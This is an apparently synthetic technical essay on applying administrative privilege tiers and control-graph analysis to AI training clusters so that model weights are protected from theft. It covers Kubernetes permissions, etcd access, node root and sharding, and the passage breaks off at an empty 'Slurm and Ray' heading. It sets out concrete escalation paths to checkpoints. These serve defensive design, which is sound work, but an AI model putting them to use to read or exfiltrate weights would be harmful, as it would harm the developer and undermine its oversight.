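# Mapping administrative privilege tiers onto machine learning infrastructure and research roles

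## What are administrative tiers, and what must an AI developer protect?

Administrative tiers sort the accounts and machines that run an organisation's computers by how much an intruder could do with each. The top tier holds anything that would let an intruder take over the rest, and it has the strictest rules and the fewest people working in it. Microsoft developed a widely known version for organisations that run on Windows, and universities are among those that have adopted it.

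A company that trains large AI models can sort its office network into the standard administrative tiers. It also has the trained model, a set of files that may have cost a hundred million dollars to produce and that many people and programs have to read every day. The designers of the office tiers did not have to decide where such files belong or how to classify the people who load them.

### How tiers stop a stolen password from climbing

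Suppose an intruder takes over an office worker's laptop. If an administrator once logged on to that laptop, the administrator's credentials (a password, or a stored value that works in place of one) may still be on it, and the intruder can use them to log on to a server. If a more powerful administrator has logged on to that server, the intruder can do the same with that administrator's credentials. A few steps like this can give the intruder control of Active Directory, and with it the ability to act as anyone in the directory. Active Directory is the Microsoft directory that records an organisation's users and machines and controls who may log on to what.

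Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* breaks this chain by dividing administrators according to what they manage. Tier 0 is the directory and every account and machine with direct or indirect administrative control over it. Loder, in *Securing Privileged Access for the AD Admin* (2017), quotes the short form of the definition, "direct control of enterprise identities". UT Austin's *Permission Tier Model* defines Tier 1 as control of enterprise servers and applications, including cloud services. Tier 2 is users' workstations.

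The main rule bars administrators from logging on to machines in a lower tier. A tier 0 administrator may not log on to a server or a workstation, and a server administrator may not log on to a workstation. This keeps powerful credentials off less secure machines, where an intruder could steal them, but it requires extra accounts. Loder, a Microsoft engineer writing for people who run Active Directory, counts up to four for one person (an ordinary account and one for each tier), admits that this is hard to do in practice, and settles for a minimum of three. He also warns that tier 0 tends to grow. If the directory's servers run as virtual machines, anyone who administers the virtual machine platform or its storage is also a tier 0 administrator, whatever their job title.

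Microsoft now recommends the three tiers only for isolated Active Directory installations. For everyone else it has the broader enterprise access model, which sorts systems into planes. In Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture*, the control plane is whatever enforces access decisions, usually the identity system. The management plane is the tooling staff use to deploy, configure and operate everything else. The data and workload plane holds what the organisation values: applications, data stores, "models, and intellectual property". Microsoft calls this last plane the main objective of most attacks.

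The old tiers map fairly directly onto the new planes. Tier 0 becomes the control plane and expands to include some network controls. Tier 1 splits between the management plane and the administration of individual workloads, and tier 2 becomes the ordinary pathways for user and application access. Microsoft's *Enterprise access model*, an earlier account of the same scheme, gives the central rule that nobody should be able to control a higher plane from a lower one.

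In the software that runs computing clusters, "control plane" means the components that send instructions to the machines doing the work. People who run training clusters use the term in this sense, which is narrower than Microsoft's identity-centred one.

Tiers limit where a credential can be used, and organisations also limit how long it works. An administrator with standing privilege holds it at all times, as does anyone who steals the account. With timed privilege, the administrator requests access when a task requires it, and the access expires afterwards. Microsoft applies a principle of "Zero Standing Access" to the staff who run Microsoft 365, and advises customers to grant privileged roles "just in time", with approval.

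Two-person approval is stricter than approval of a timed role, which can still leave its holder acting alone until the role expires. With two-person approval, the system lets each action take effect only when a second authorised person agrees. The US standards body NIST calls this dual authorization. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reproduces NIST's definition along with two cautions. Organisations should consider rotating the pairs to make collusion harder, and should think about what happens when an emergency leaves no time to find the second person.

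### What a thief gets from a checkpoint

The weights of a model are the numbers it has learned in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), focuses on them because they are the product of all the data, algorithms and computing time that went into the model. It cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights can use the model without training it. The thief needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The stolen copy also runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

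A frontier model's weights are somewhat easier to protect than its architecture because they take up terabytes. RAND argues that this size makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent, whereas an engineer can memorise the architecture.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, often with the extra state that the training program needs to resume where it stopped. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of openly released language models, describes how often checkpoints were saved for its largest model, which has 375 billion weights. Pre-training ran for 450,000 steps with a checkpoint about every 250 steps, or roughly 1,800 in total. The team deleted most of them during training and usually kept one every 5,000 steps for evaluation, which leaves about 90 full copies from that stage of one model. A developer with secret weights would have to guard each of these copies.

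### One training job, from submission to service

A cluster is a group of machines that software manages as a single system. Each machine is called a node, and anyone with root access to a node has unrestricted administrative control over it.

The job begins when a researcher submits it. In the *K2-Horizon* project, the researcher used an in-house tool that can launch a run or stop it cleanly and passes requests to Slurm, a common scheduler. Training runs used dedicated accounts with their own priority because other work shared the cluster. The identity team, which runs the researcher's login, and the engineers who maintain the submission tool typically have administrative power at this step. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends that only authorised users be able to start or change a training run, which makes the submission tool a security control.

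Next the scheduler decides which nodes will run the job. Kubernetes is the other common system in this field. Its scheduler is part of the control plane, and an agent on every node makes sure that the assigned programs are running, as Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* explains. A platform or cluster team usually administers this layer, but if the developer rents a managed service, the cloud provider runs the control plane.

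The node then starts the program, which needs an identity to run under. Slurm ordinarily runs a job as the user who submitted it. Kubernetes gives the job a service account, which is an identity for a program rather than a person, and a short-lived token that the program presents when it makes a request. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, a job whose author names no account gets a default one with almost no permissions. Whoever administers permissions in the cluster, or in the cloud account behind it, must therefore grant the right to read checkpoints. System administrators control the node itself because they have root access.

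Once running, the job reads its data from a shared file system maintained by storage administrators, loads an earlier checkpoint if there is one, and writes new ones. In a *K2-Horizon* run, every processor saved and reloaded its own pieces of the checkpoint. A scheduled program then copied finished checkpoints to Amazon S3, a commercial storage service, which adds Amazon and the developer's own cloud administrators to the list.

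Training jobs usually reload their weights without waiting for a human. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a cluster of 504 graphics processors, the chips that do the training. It also reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while training its Llama 3 model on a much larger cluster. After an interruption, the job restarts from its last checkpoint. On Lablup's cluster, the typical gap between automatic retries was 11 minutes, and storage delivered an average of around 150 gigabytes a second during restarts. At that speed, and at two bytes for each weight, the largest *K2-Horizon* model could be read in about five seconds. A model's size may slow a thief who has to get the file out of the building, but it is no obstacle inside the cluster. Requiring two-person approval every time a job reloads its own weights would be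 impractical. If that control has a place, it is when someone grants the job access or copies a checkpoint elsewhere.

Lablup's cluster also shows how many parties can be involved. Five organisations shared its monitoring data: the model developer Upstage, the operator SKT, the scheduler's maker Lablup, the chip company NVIDIA and the storage company VAST Data. According to Lablup, no single team could have isolated one storage bottleneck, which appeared only at around 60 nodes. Seeing monitoring data is very different from being able to read files, and the report gives no sign that all five could read the model. But a developer who lists administrators from its own staff directory may well leave some out.

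Finally, a copy of the finished model goes to the inference fleet, the machines that run it to answer users. A production team normally administers these machines. It has different habits from the research side and a strong interest in keeping the service running. Other copies go elsewhere, and RAND lists five environments where a developer has to protect a model: training, research on trained models, the company's internal use, public access through an interface, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises.

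### Who might come for the weights

How strictly to guard all this depends on the attacker. RAND's 2024 report set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each corresponding to a class of attack. The attacker descriptions below come from that report, as reproduced in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

| Level | Attack it should resist | Rough scale of the attack |
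|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far less money and skill but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources behind them |
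| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A thousand specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL4 means resisting the standard operations of a capable state. RAND estimated that the leading states can each mount more than a hundred such operations a year. SL5 is for the few targets those states prioritize most, and it requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of their attacks on such targets. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach.

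Insider threats fall under SL3 in RAND's framework. A company at SL2 has sensible password, patching and logging practices, but RAND still lists insiders among its biggest remaining risks. A researcher with access to checkpoints is exactly the kind of insider RAND has in mind, so SL3 is the lowest level at which classifying researchers becomes a security question that the framework is meant to address.

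The RAND report offers advice, and describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". RAND based them largely on interviews with some thirty experts, who mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. The levels are a useful common vocabulary, but a claim to have "reached SL4" means much less than a certificate would. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since relabelled them WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish protecting weights from protecting research ideas. Thiergart and colleagues are trying to turn the top level into specific controls. Their draft of March 2026 puts every system that needs direct access to the weights inside a weight enclave,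 an isolated part of an already isolated network.

### Why control of identities is the wrong measure for weights

Administrative tiers in office IT rank an account by what it can take control of. A researcher who loads model checkpoints may not administer any servers, directories, or other people's accounts. Microsoft's model would place her on an ordinary user pathway, where Microsoft expects the damage from a stolen account to be "limited compared to privileged access". That is a fair assumption for most office staff, but her jobs read the whole model in unencrypted form. She, or an intruder with her credentials, could therefore steal it without the privilege escalation that tiers are meant to prevent.

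Microsoft's newer scheme partly addresses this point. It split the old tier 1 partly to draw attention to systems and roles with ["high intrinsic business value, but limited technical control"], which describes a researcher with a checkpoint well. The scheme still gives the strongest protection to the control plane, because capturing it often brings indirect control of everything else. That reasoning also applies at an AI company, where whoever controls identities can grant themselves read access, but it doesn't cover the people and programs that already have that access.

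Stolen weights are also harder to recover from than a damaged directory. Loder describes an intruder who corrupts user records without gaining control of Active Directory itself. The owners still control the directory, so they can repair the damage more easily. Resetting every password in the company, however, does nothing to a copy of the weights on someone else's disk. RAND proposes reducing the exposure by making most people use weights through a restricted interface. Until a developer does that, it has to track weight-reading access, the ability to obtain the weights in unencrypted form, separately from administrative power, because an account can have one in full and none of the other.

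## How can one test whether a system belongs at the highest tier?

Under the clean source principle in Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy*, anything a system depends on for its security must be at least as trustworthy as the system itself. That includes whatever can control the system, directly or through other systems. The principle is a better starting point for filling the highest tier than a list of important-looking systems, because an intruder can often reach an important system through one that nobody thought to list. Microsoft acknowledges that most companies have many thousands of these control relationships, which build on one another and sometimes form loops, so applying the principle requires a systematic way to trace them.

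### The control graph

Treat every machine, service and account as a point. Draw an arrow from system u to system v when someone who controls u can take control of v without anyone else's consent. A control path is a chain of such arrows. The highest tier for a protected asset t is then t itself plus every system from which a path leads to t:

Z(t) = {t} ∪ {u : u → … → t}

The arrows point the way an intruder would travel, which can be opposite to the direction of authority in the organisation chart. If an administrator logs on to a laptop, the arrow runs from the laptop to the administrator's account. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021) describes the typical pattern, in which account A administers computer B and B's memory holds account C's credentials, so A controls C.

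An ordinary access review shows that A administers B but misses the step from B to C. SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) blames this gap for much of the difference between how secure a company looks on paper and how secure it is. SpecterOps is a security company that makes BloodHound, a tool for drawing these graphs. The company has found businesses where every user was a local administrator on every workstation, sometimes for years, and nobody noticed because nobody used the access.

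SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* explains when BloodHound treats a permission as an arrow. Control of the starting point must give an attacker enough control of the end point to use the end point's own arrows. For example, a service desk that can reset Bob's password without knowing the old one controls Bob's account. BloodHound also counts permission to read certain stored passwords, since a password gives access to the account it belongs to.

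Chains of control often cross from one team's systems to another's. SpecterOps' *The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025) traces one that ends at a private GitHub repository. Its users log in through Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud identity service, and the company copies its Entra accounts from its own Active Directory. An intruder who controls Active Directory can therefore reach the repository, whose administrator may never have thought about Active Directory.

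Once the arrows are in place, a backward search finds the highest tier:

1. Put the protected asset in the set, and also on a list of systems to examine.
2. Take a system off the list and find every arrow that ends at it.
3. If the system at the start of an arrow is not yet in the set, add it to the set and to the list.
4. Go back to step 2 until the list is empty.

The search lists each system only once, so loops do no harm. It also checks each arrow only once and never has to count paths. SpecterOps calculates that ten systems with links in both directions between every pair have 3,628,800 paths that visit them all, but there are only 90 arrows to check. The hard part is recording the arrows. If one is missing, the search can overlook the system it starts from and every system that leads there.

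### Competing definitions of tier zero

Microsoft's original definition of tier zero shifts from direct control of identities to direct or indirect control of the directory "and all the assets in it". In *What is Tier Zero*, a SpecterOps post written with Jonas Bülow Knudsen, Shamir and Kohler (2023) find this confusing and ask whether control has to be direct, and whether an account that controls every asset but one still qualifies. Using the graph resolves both questions, because a path of any length counts and it has to reach only one named asset.

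Their own definition of tier zero is "assets in control of enterprise identities and their security dependencies". Control here means any relationship that can *contribute* to compromising an asset or can stop it from working. SpecterOps' *Getting Started with BHE* (2025) keeps the same wording.

"Contribute" is much broader than "be enough". A password is still a dependency when the account also requires a hardware token, even though a thief with only the password can't log in. Shamir and Kohler also include the directory group Domain Controllers, which holds one of the two permissions needed to copy the directory's secrets, although they know of no way to take over the directory through it. But someone who controls the group can remove servers from it and disrupt the copying of data between them. Under the arrow test, the group is outside the highest tier unless the company decides that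 keeping the directory running is itself something to protect.

The arrow test is the right one for finding systems whose capture alone would be enough. The broader SpecterOps definition suits a defender who expects the attacker to have already captured something else. A developer aiming for RAND's SL4 or SL5 has reason to apply both, because it can reasonably expect this of the state attackers at those levels.

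Both definitions start from identities, so an AI developer has to repeat the search with the weights as the protected asset. SpecterOps now makes much the same point about companies in general. It argues that few people outside security care about tier zero for its own sake, and that most want to protect things like regulated data and intellectual property.

### A separate arrow for reading

A reading arrow runs from a system to the weights when control of that system is enough to read them. A thief's route consists of zero or more control arrows followed by one reading arrow. The reading arrow comes last because weights, unlike a stored password, do not give access to anything else. A backward search that starts from all the direct readers at once and follows only control arrows will find everyone who could end up with a copy.

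A second search, starting from the checkpoint store, finds who could delete or replace the files. The two searches can give very different results. For example, a storage administrator who handles only encrypted files may be able to destroy every checkpoint without being able to read any, while a researcher may have read-only access to all of them. Combining the searches would wrongly list the researcher as able to delete or replace checkpoints, and could lead the company to guard against sabotage when its actual risk is theft.

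### Steps that need two people

Two-person approval creates a step with two sources, and an intruder needs both. The backward search can't handle this, because it would add each source as if it were enough alone. Searching forwards from each system in turn solves this. Each search starts with the intruder holding only one system, u. It follows the arrows from u and from every system it reaches, but takes a joint step only when the intruder already holds both sources. If the search reaches the protected asset, u belongs at the highest tier. This takes one search per system instead of one overall, which is still quick. Starting from pairs of systems shows which combinations would be enough.

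BloodHound also has to handle joint steps, such as using two directory permissions that SpecterOps describes as harmless separately but that together let an attacker copy the directory's secrets. BloodHound combines the two permissions into a single arrow. With two-person approval, different people are supposed to hold the two halves, so one has to check whether any single system controls both people's accounts. The identity provider, which handles logins, often does. Someone who controls it can log in as the requester and then as the approver, so it stays in the highest tier despite the approval rule.

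The approval system can have the same weakness. If one administrator can appoint approvers, lower the number required or switch the rule off, that administrator has an ordinary arrow to whatever the rule was protecting. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval*, documentation from a company that stores data for other businesses, shows how much work it takes to close this gap. Every policy must include a rule requiring approval for changes to the approval system itself. The rule also covers single sign-on settings, because those determine who can log in as an approver. Resetting an approver's password or turning off their second login factor requires approval as well.

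A customer can still undo the protection by choosing settings that let one person act alone. Snowflake allows the minimum to be set to one approval, and by default it counts the requester's own approval if the requester is a listed approver. Snowflake recommends requiring at least two approvals. Its support staff can also intervene in an emergency after a formal request, so the graph needs a point for Snowflake's support process.

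Google, in guidance on designing secure systems, warns that the policy deciding who may do what can become one of the most sensitive pieces of configuration a company has. It also notes that an engineer may feel uncomfortable refusing a request, and that a reviewer may miss a carefully built malicious change. Google therefore prefers that a second person approve one narrow action rather than membership in a powerful group, because the approver can then see exactly what they are agreeing to. If the approver always agrees, the requester can in effect act alone.

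### Ten assets, worked through

An imaginary developer has ten assets. Its scheduler assigns jobs to training nodes. A configuration server manages the settings of the nodes and of the scheduler's own machine. A build runner turns source code into the programs that jobs run. It gets outside software from an internal copy called a package mirror. The checkpoint store holds only encrypted files, and a separate key service holds the keys. Researchers can run jobs that load the weights, but they don't have root on the nodes. Jobs can add checkpoints but can't alter old ones, and loading a checkpoint can't start a program hidden inside it. Real clusters may differ on any of these points, which would change the arrows.

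| Asset | What control of it gives | Can reach a readable copy | Can control the store | Can reach a readable copy after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training node | The weights its jobs load | Yes | No | Yes |
| Researcher account | The weights it may load | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scheduler | Training node | Yes | No | Yes |
| Configuration server | Training node and scheduler | Yes | No | Yes |
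| Build runner | Training node | Yes | No | No |
| Package mirror | Build runner | Yes | No | No |
| Researcher laptop | Researcher account | Yes | No | Yes |
| Identity provider | Every other asset except the laptop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoint store | Encrypted files | No | Yes | No |
| Key service | Keys | No | No | No |

The search for readers starts from the training node and the researcher account. The next pass adds the scheduler, configuration server, build runner, laptop and identity provider. The pass after that adds the package mirror, and the search ends there with eight of the ten assets in the set.

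The checkpoint store and the key service are the only two of the ten systems that stay out of the highest tier, though most people would probably have listed them first. Neither alone lets someone read the weights, but the two together do. Shamir and Kohler's definition would include both as dependencies, which would put all ten systems in the tier.

Only the store itself and the identity provider can control the store. A single search that counted read access as control would have listed nine assets as able to destroy the old checkpoints.

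The developer can remove the arrow from the build runner to the training node by setting up a second build system, with different administrators and its own supply of packages, and having the nodes run a program only if both systems have produced exactly the same one. The build runner can then no longer take over a node alone. When the search runs again, the build runner and the package mirror both drop out of the set, and six of the original ten assets remain. If both build systems installed software from the same mirror, the mirror would control both and would stay in the set.

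Some cuts leave the set the same size. Google discusses automation that pushes configuration files to web servers, where stealing the automation's credentials can be equivalent to taking over every server. If someone else signs each file and the servers reject unsigned ones, a thief who controls the automation can't push a malicious file. Suppose the imaginary developer uses signing to cut the arrow from its configuration server to the training node, but leaves the build runner's arrow in place. The set still has eight members, because the configuration server also controls the scheduler, which controls the node.

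### Does the test sweep in most of the company?

A tier that covers eight assets out of ten does little to separate them, and the problem is no smaller in real companies. SpecterOps (2025) reports in a datasheet that, on average, more than 70% of the users in an Active Directory domain have a path to tier zero. Ngo (2026), in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, also gives about 70%, but cites Atkinson, which is the name of SpecterOps' chief technology officer, so this is probably not independent confirmation.

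SpecterOps has also reported that in roughly 95% of enterprises, the group containing a domain's users has a path to tier zero, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 70% of users having one. The company sells a product for this problem, and its numbers come from its own customers. But even 35% of users would be far too many to put under the strictest rules.

The best reply is that a path to the top can be treated as a fault to repair instead of a reason to promote whatever lies at its start. The paid version of SpecterOps's BloodHound works this way. It starts with the accounts and groups that have full control, adds the members of those groups, then adds the containers and policies that govern them, and draws a boundary there. It reports any remaining control from outside that boundary as a path to remove. Under this approach, most of the 70% are evidence of bad configuration and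 do not belong in tier zero.

Removing a single permission can close many attack paths. Kohler (2022), in *3 Foundational Pillars for Attack Path Management*, imagines a help desk worker, Riley, who owns a server that later becomes one of the directory's own servers. The rest of the help desk can reset Riley's password, and a script has just logged in as Riley on every workstation in the company, so most of the company can now reach the directory through Riley. Removing Riley's ownership of the server closes all of those routes. Kohler recommends ranking such choke points by how many users can get through them. One might let in 93% of users while others let in 41% or 10%.

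There is some evidence that cutting attack paths works at scale. In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon tested a system in 2009 on an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. It enabled administrators to reduce by 96% the number of machines from which an intruder could launch a large attack by moving from machine to machine with the privileges of whoever was logged in. SpecterOps says its customers often reduced their exposure by more than 30% in the first month, and that one had removed every path to tier zero after six months. Those are a vendor's success stories, but they do suggest that the 70% is not inevitable.

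Cutting an arrow takes staff time. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) gives the example of an administrator who needs an hour to check, report and carry out each cut, and so can make eight in a working day. It also counts added monitoring as a way of blocking an arrow, which is too generous for deciding tiers because monitoring may catch an intruder but leaves the path in place.

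If every arrow were equally easy to remove, finding the fewest cuts that separate a group of accounts from one asset would be a standard problem with fast, exact solutions. Ngo explains that real cases are harder because some permissions are essential to the company's work, and software often can't identify them. His method shows an administrator risky paths and adapts to what the administrator is willing to remove. He proves that this problem and the others in his thesis are computationally intractable, so he uses approximations on large networks.

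The scheduler can't work without its arrow to a node, because its purpose is to schedule jobs there. A workable rule is to cut every arrow the company can work without, and to protect the starting point of each remaining arrow as strictly as its end point. This rule removes accidental members of the highest tier, such as the package mirror, but keeps the scheduler. The tier will therefore shrink less in a training cluster, where many systems handle the weights by design, than in an office network with many forgotten permissions.

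Cuts also don't last unless someone keeps checking them. SpecterOps describes customers who worked with Microsoft to set up tiers and later examined the result with BloodHound. They found that many paths were still open and that small permission changes had further weakened tiers that had taken more than a year to build.

Separating clusters by the sensitivity of their models keeps more people out of the set. Suppose the imaginary developer, before making any cuts, moves its older models to a second cluster with its own copies of everything except the identity provider. Only eight of its nineteen assets then have a path to a readable copy of the newest model. The second cluster's researchers, laptops and build systems no longer do. This works only to the extent that the clusters are separate. If both used the same package mirror, anyone who controlled it could reach both sets of weights.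 SpecterOps sells a similar product called Privilege Zones, which lets a company draw boundaries by sensitivity or business function and then look for paths that cross them.

Even within the highest tier, some assets need attention before others. A simple score adds up the models that control of a system would expose, with more weight for the more sensitive ones:

exposure(u) = Σ w(m), summed over every model m whose weights u can reach

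The exposure score measures what an intruder gains after getting in. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management* calls this the blast radius. Kohler's ranking instead counts the users who can get in through a choke point, which shows which path to cut first. If the developer with two clusters has one model in each and gives the newer model a weight of 100 and the older one a weight of 1, the identity provider scores 101. A researcher's laptop scores 100 in the cluster with the newer model and 1 in the other.

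## Does running the scheduler, or having root on a node, amount to holding the checkpoints?

In the ten-asset example, the scheduler was a single system with an arrow to the training node. On a real cluster, several programs with different administrators share the scheduling, and not all of them give access to the weights. Someone who controls a Kubernetes cluster's entire control plane can read every checkpoint that any job on the cluster can read. The component Kubernetes calls the scheduler only picks a node for each waiting job, and controlling it alone is usually not enough to read checkpoints. Root on a node gives access to whatever the jobs on that node can read, which is often a complete copy of the model.

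### How Kubernetes handles a request

Kubernetes runs programs in containers, which are partly isolated from the machine underneath, and groups the containers into pods. To start a training job, the submission tool asks the cluster to create pods. The request goes to the API server, which is the cluster's main entrance, and passes through four stages that Kubernetes documents in order:

1. Authentication. The API server checks a certificate or token and attaches a username to the request. Kubernetes stores no human users of its own, so it depends on an outside system, usually the company's identity provider, to establish who someone is.
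2. Authorisation. The API server checks whether that user may perform that action on that kind of object.
3. Admission control. Further programs inspect the contents of the request and can change or reject it. They act on requests that create, change or delete something, and not on plain reads.
4. Storage. The API server writes the new object to etcd, the database that holds the state of the cluster.

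The scheduler then picks a node for the pod. An agent on that node, the kubelet, attaches the pod's storage, supplies its credentials and starts the containers.

The second stage normally uses role-based access control. A role is a list of permissions, and a binding gives the role to a user, a group or a service account. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, a binding can apply to the whole cluster or to one namespace, a named section of the cluster.

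This kind of control can stop someone from creating pods, but *KubeFence* (Cesarano and Natella, 2025) points out that it can't restrict what a person who may create pods writes in the pod's specification. The specification names the service account, the storage to attach and any special privileges on the node. Only admission control checks those fields, so a developer who sets up roles carefully but leaves admission control at its defaults has restricted who can create pods but not what those pods can access.

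Anyone who can reach etcd directly avoids all these checks. The Kubernetes documentation treats access to etcd as equivalent to root in the cluster and advises that ideally only the API server should have it. Read access is nearly as bad as write access, because a reader can use the database's contents to gain more access "fairly quickly", according to Kubernetes' *Securing a Cluster*. The documentation also warns that a certificate issued only for checking etcd's health can typically read and write everything in the database, and that the cluster's audit log doesn't record that access.

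Backups of etcd need the same care, because a snapshot contains the whole state of the cluster, including Secrets, the objects in which Kubernetes keeps passwords and keys. Kubernetes stores Secrets unencrypted by default, so whoever runs the backup server may hold the storage credentials of every training job without having an account on the cluster. Encrypting Secrets before they reach etcd prevents this, provided the key is not stored with the backups.

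### Permissions that give more than their names suggest

A training job can reach its checkpoints through its service account, a credential in a Secret, or a storage volume that the kubelet attaches. Anyone who can use one of these can read what the job reads. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* lists permissions that let their holders gain more access than an administrator may have intended, and most of the rows below come from it.

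| Permission | What else it gives | Why it leads to a job's checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Create workloads in a namespace | Use of any service account, Secret or volume there | A new pod can run with the training job's identity |
| List Secrets | Their contents as well as their names | The contents may include a storage credential |
| Enter running containers | Commands inside a job that is already running | The job's token and files are there |
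| Request service account tokens | Tokens for accounts that already exist | The token works as the job's own |
| Impersonate users | All the rights of those users | One of them can probably create workloads |
| Bind or escalate roles | Rights the holder did not have before | The holder can obtain any permission in this table |
| Reach the node agent through its general permission | Commands in every container on the node | Same as entering the containers, but outside the audit log |
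| Create storage volumes freely | The node's own file system | Other containers' data and the kubelet's credentials are on it |
| Control admission programs | A view of every object they check, and sometimes the power to alter it | They can change a training pod before it starts |

The permission in the first row causes the most trouble because researchers need it to do their work. Withholding the right to read Secrets doesn't help much because, according to the Kubernetes documentation, a user who can create a pod that uses a Secret can see its value even where policy forbids reading it directly. Permission to create a deployment, which creates pods on the user's behalf, has the same effect.

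The official advice is to use separate namespaces for resources that need different levels of trust, and to consider boundaries inside a namespace weak. An AI developer following this advice would give jobs that read the newest model their own namespace and service accounts, and would count everyone who can create workloads there as able to read the weights. Someone who can create workloads only in another namespace would not be counted, unless they can create pods with special powers over a node that the sensitive jobs also use.

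An access review can miss some of these rights. Members of the built-in system:masters group bypass authorisation, so removing their role bindings doesn't reduce their access. A wildcard permission also covers object types added later. Someone who can edit a namespace's labels may be able to loosen the rules on what its pods can do. And because Kubernetes identifies users only by name, a new user with the same name as a deleted one inherits any rights still bound to that name.

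### What root on a node exposes

Someone with root on a node can read the storage that the kubelet has attached for jobs there and the credentials it has supplied to those jobs. They can also read the weights in main memory while a job loads them, and in the memory of the accelerators (the chips that do the training) while the job runs. Encrypted disks don't prevent this, because the job needs the weights unencrypted. Nor does a shared file system that refuses requests from root, because root can act as any other user on the machine. Some hardware can hide memory from a machine's administrator, but Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE* warns that its confidential nodes do not protect workloads from authorised users with node-level access.

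People can effectively have root on a node without an administrator's login. Kubernetes' *Security* describes a "Privileged" policy that places no restrictions on pods, so a pod running under it can bypass the usual isolation of its containers. The project intends this policy for infrastructure software that trusted users manage. A researcher who may create privileged pods has node root in practice, regardless of job title. The stricter "Baseline" policy forbids privileged containers and access to the node's file system, and an ordinary training job seems unlikely to need an exception.

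Kubernetes limits how far root on one node can reach into the rest of the cluster, mainly through the node authoriser, a set of rules for requests from kubelets. According to Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization*, a kubelet can read only the Secrets and volumes that belong to pods on its own node, and since version 1.34 it can read only those pods' records too. A companion feature limits what a kubelet can change, but administrators should check that it is on. Older installations may have kubelets whose credentials lack the expected group and name, and the rules don't cover these.

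Kubernetes also ties each job's short-lived token to its pod, so deleting the pod immediately cancels the token for any service that checks with the cluster. Services that check only the signature and expiry date, as outside services such as cloud storage commonly do, keep accepting the token until it expires.

Token expiry does little to prevent bulk theft. The shortest token that Kubernetes issues lasts ten minutes, and a node with a 400-gigabit-per-second link to storage could in principle read the largest *K2-Horizon* model in 15 seconds. Short lifetimes still help against someone who finds an old token in a log or a backup.

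Dedicated nodes probably help more. By default, Kubernetes lets any pod run on any node, so a job that reads the newest model may eventually run on every machine in the cluster, and root on any of them could then expose the model. A developer can limit this access to the administrators of one pool of nodes by reserving that pool for these jobs. Pods can often obtain their node's own cloud credentials, so those credentials should not grant read access to checkpoints.

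The pool should also exclude management software with broad permissions over the cluster. The node authoriser restricts the kubelet, but root can use the credentials of any pod on the machine, including those of a program authorised to create pods anywhere in the cluster. If such a program runs on every node, root on any one of them gives access to all the others. *KubeCap* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which an intruder who had escaped from a container used such a program's service account to get from one node to the entire cluster.

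The Kubernetes scheduler's default role doesn't let it create pods or read Secrets. Kubernetes' *Hardening Guide* warns that a misconfigured scheduler can target particular nodes and evict their workloads, which threatens the running of the cluster. But someone who controls the scheduler and also has root on one unimportant node could have a sensitive job placed there, and the node authoriser would then let that node read the job's Secrets. Running sensitive jobs in a separate cluster avoids this. Root on the machine where the scheduler runs can give more access than control of the scheduler alone, because that machine often also hosts the API server and etcd.

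### How much of a large model one node holds

A large training job splits, or shards, the weights over many machines, so one might expect root on a single node to yield only a fragment. If the software divides one copy evenly over m nodes, each node holds

share of one node = (number of weights × bytes per weight) / m

The largest *K2-Horizon* model takes up 750 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If a hypothetical cluster of 512 nodes trained 64 copies of it in parallel, with each copy split across eight nodes, each node would hold about 94 gigabytes, or an eighth of the model. An intruder who knew the layout would need root on eight nodes, one for each part, and could choose any of 64 nodes for each part. An intruder who took over nodes at random would need about 21 on average to get every part, or 4% of the cluster.

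Another common method splits a single copy across all 512 nodes, so each stores about 1.5 gigabytes, or 0.2%. Someone with root on one node for a single training step can still see the whole model, because the accelerators can't calculate with only their own piece. During each step, every accelerator collects the full weights of one layer, uses them, discards them and moves on to the next, so the whole model passes through every node's memory.

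In most clusters the memory calculation hardly matters, because the job's credential can read the complete checkpoint. The job usually needs that access because it may restart on different nodes with a different split. Sharding would be a barrier only if each node's credential covered only its own shards and the layout never brought the other shards through that node's memory. A developer could build this, but would have to issue new credentials whenever the layout changed.

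Smaller jobs lack even this protection. A node with eight accelerators of 141 gigabytes each has 1,128 gigabytes of accelerator memory, enough for the whole 750-gigabyte model. Root on a node that evaluates the finished model can therefore expose more of it than root on a node that trains it.

### Slurm and Ray

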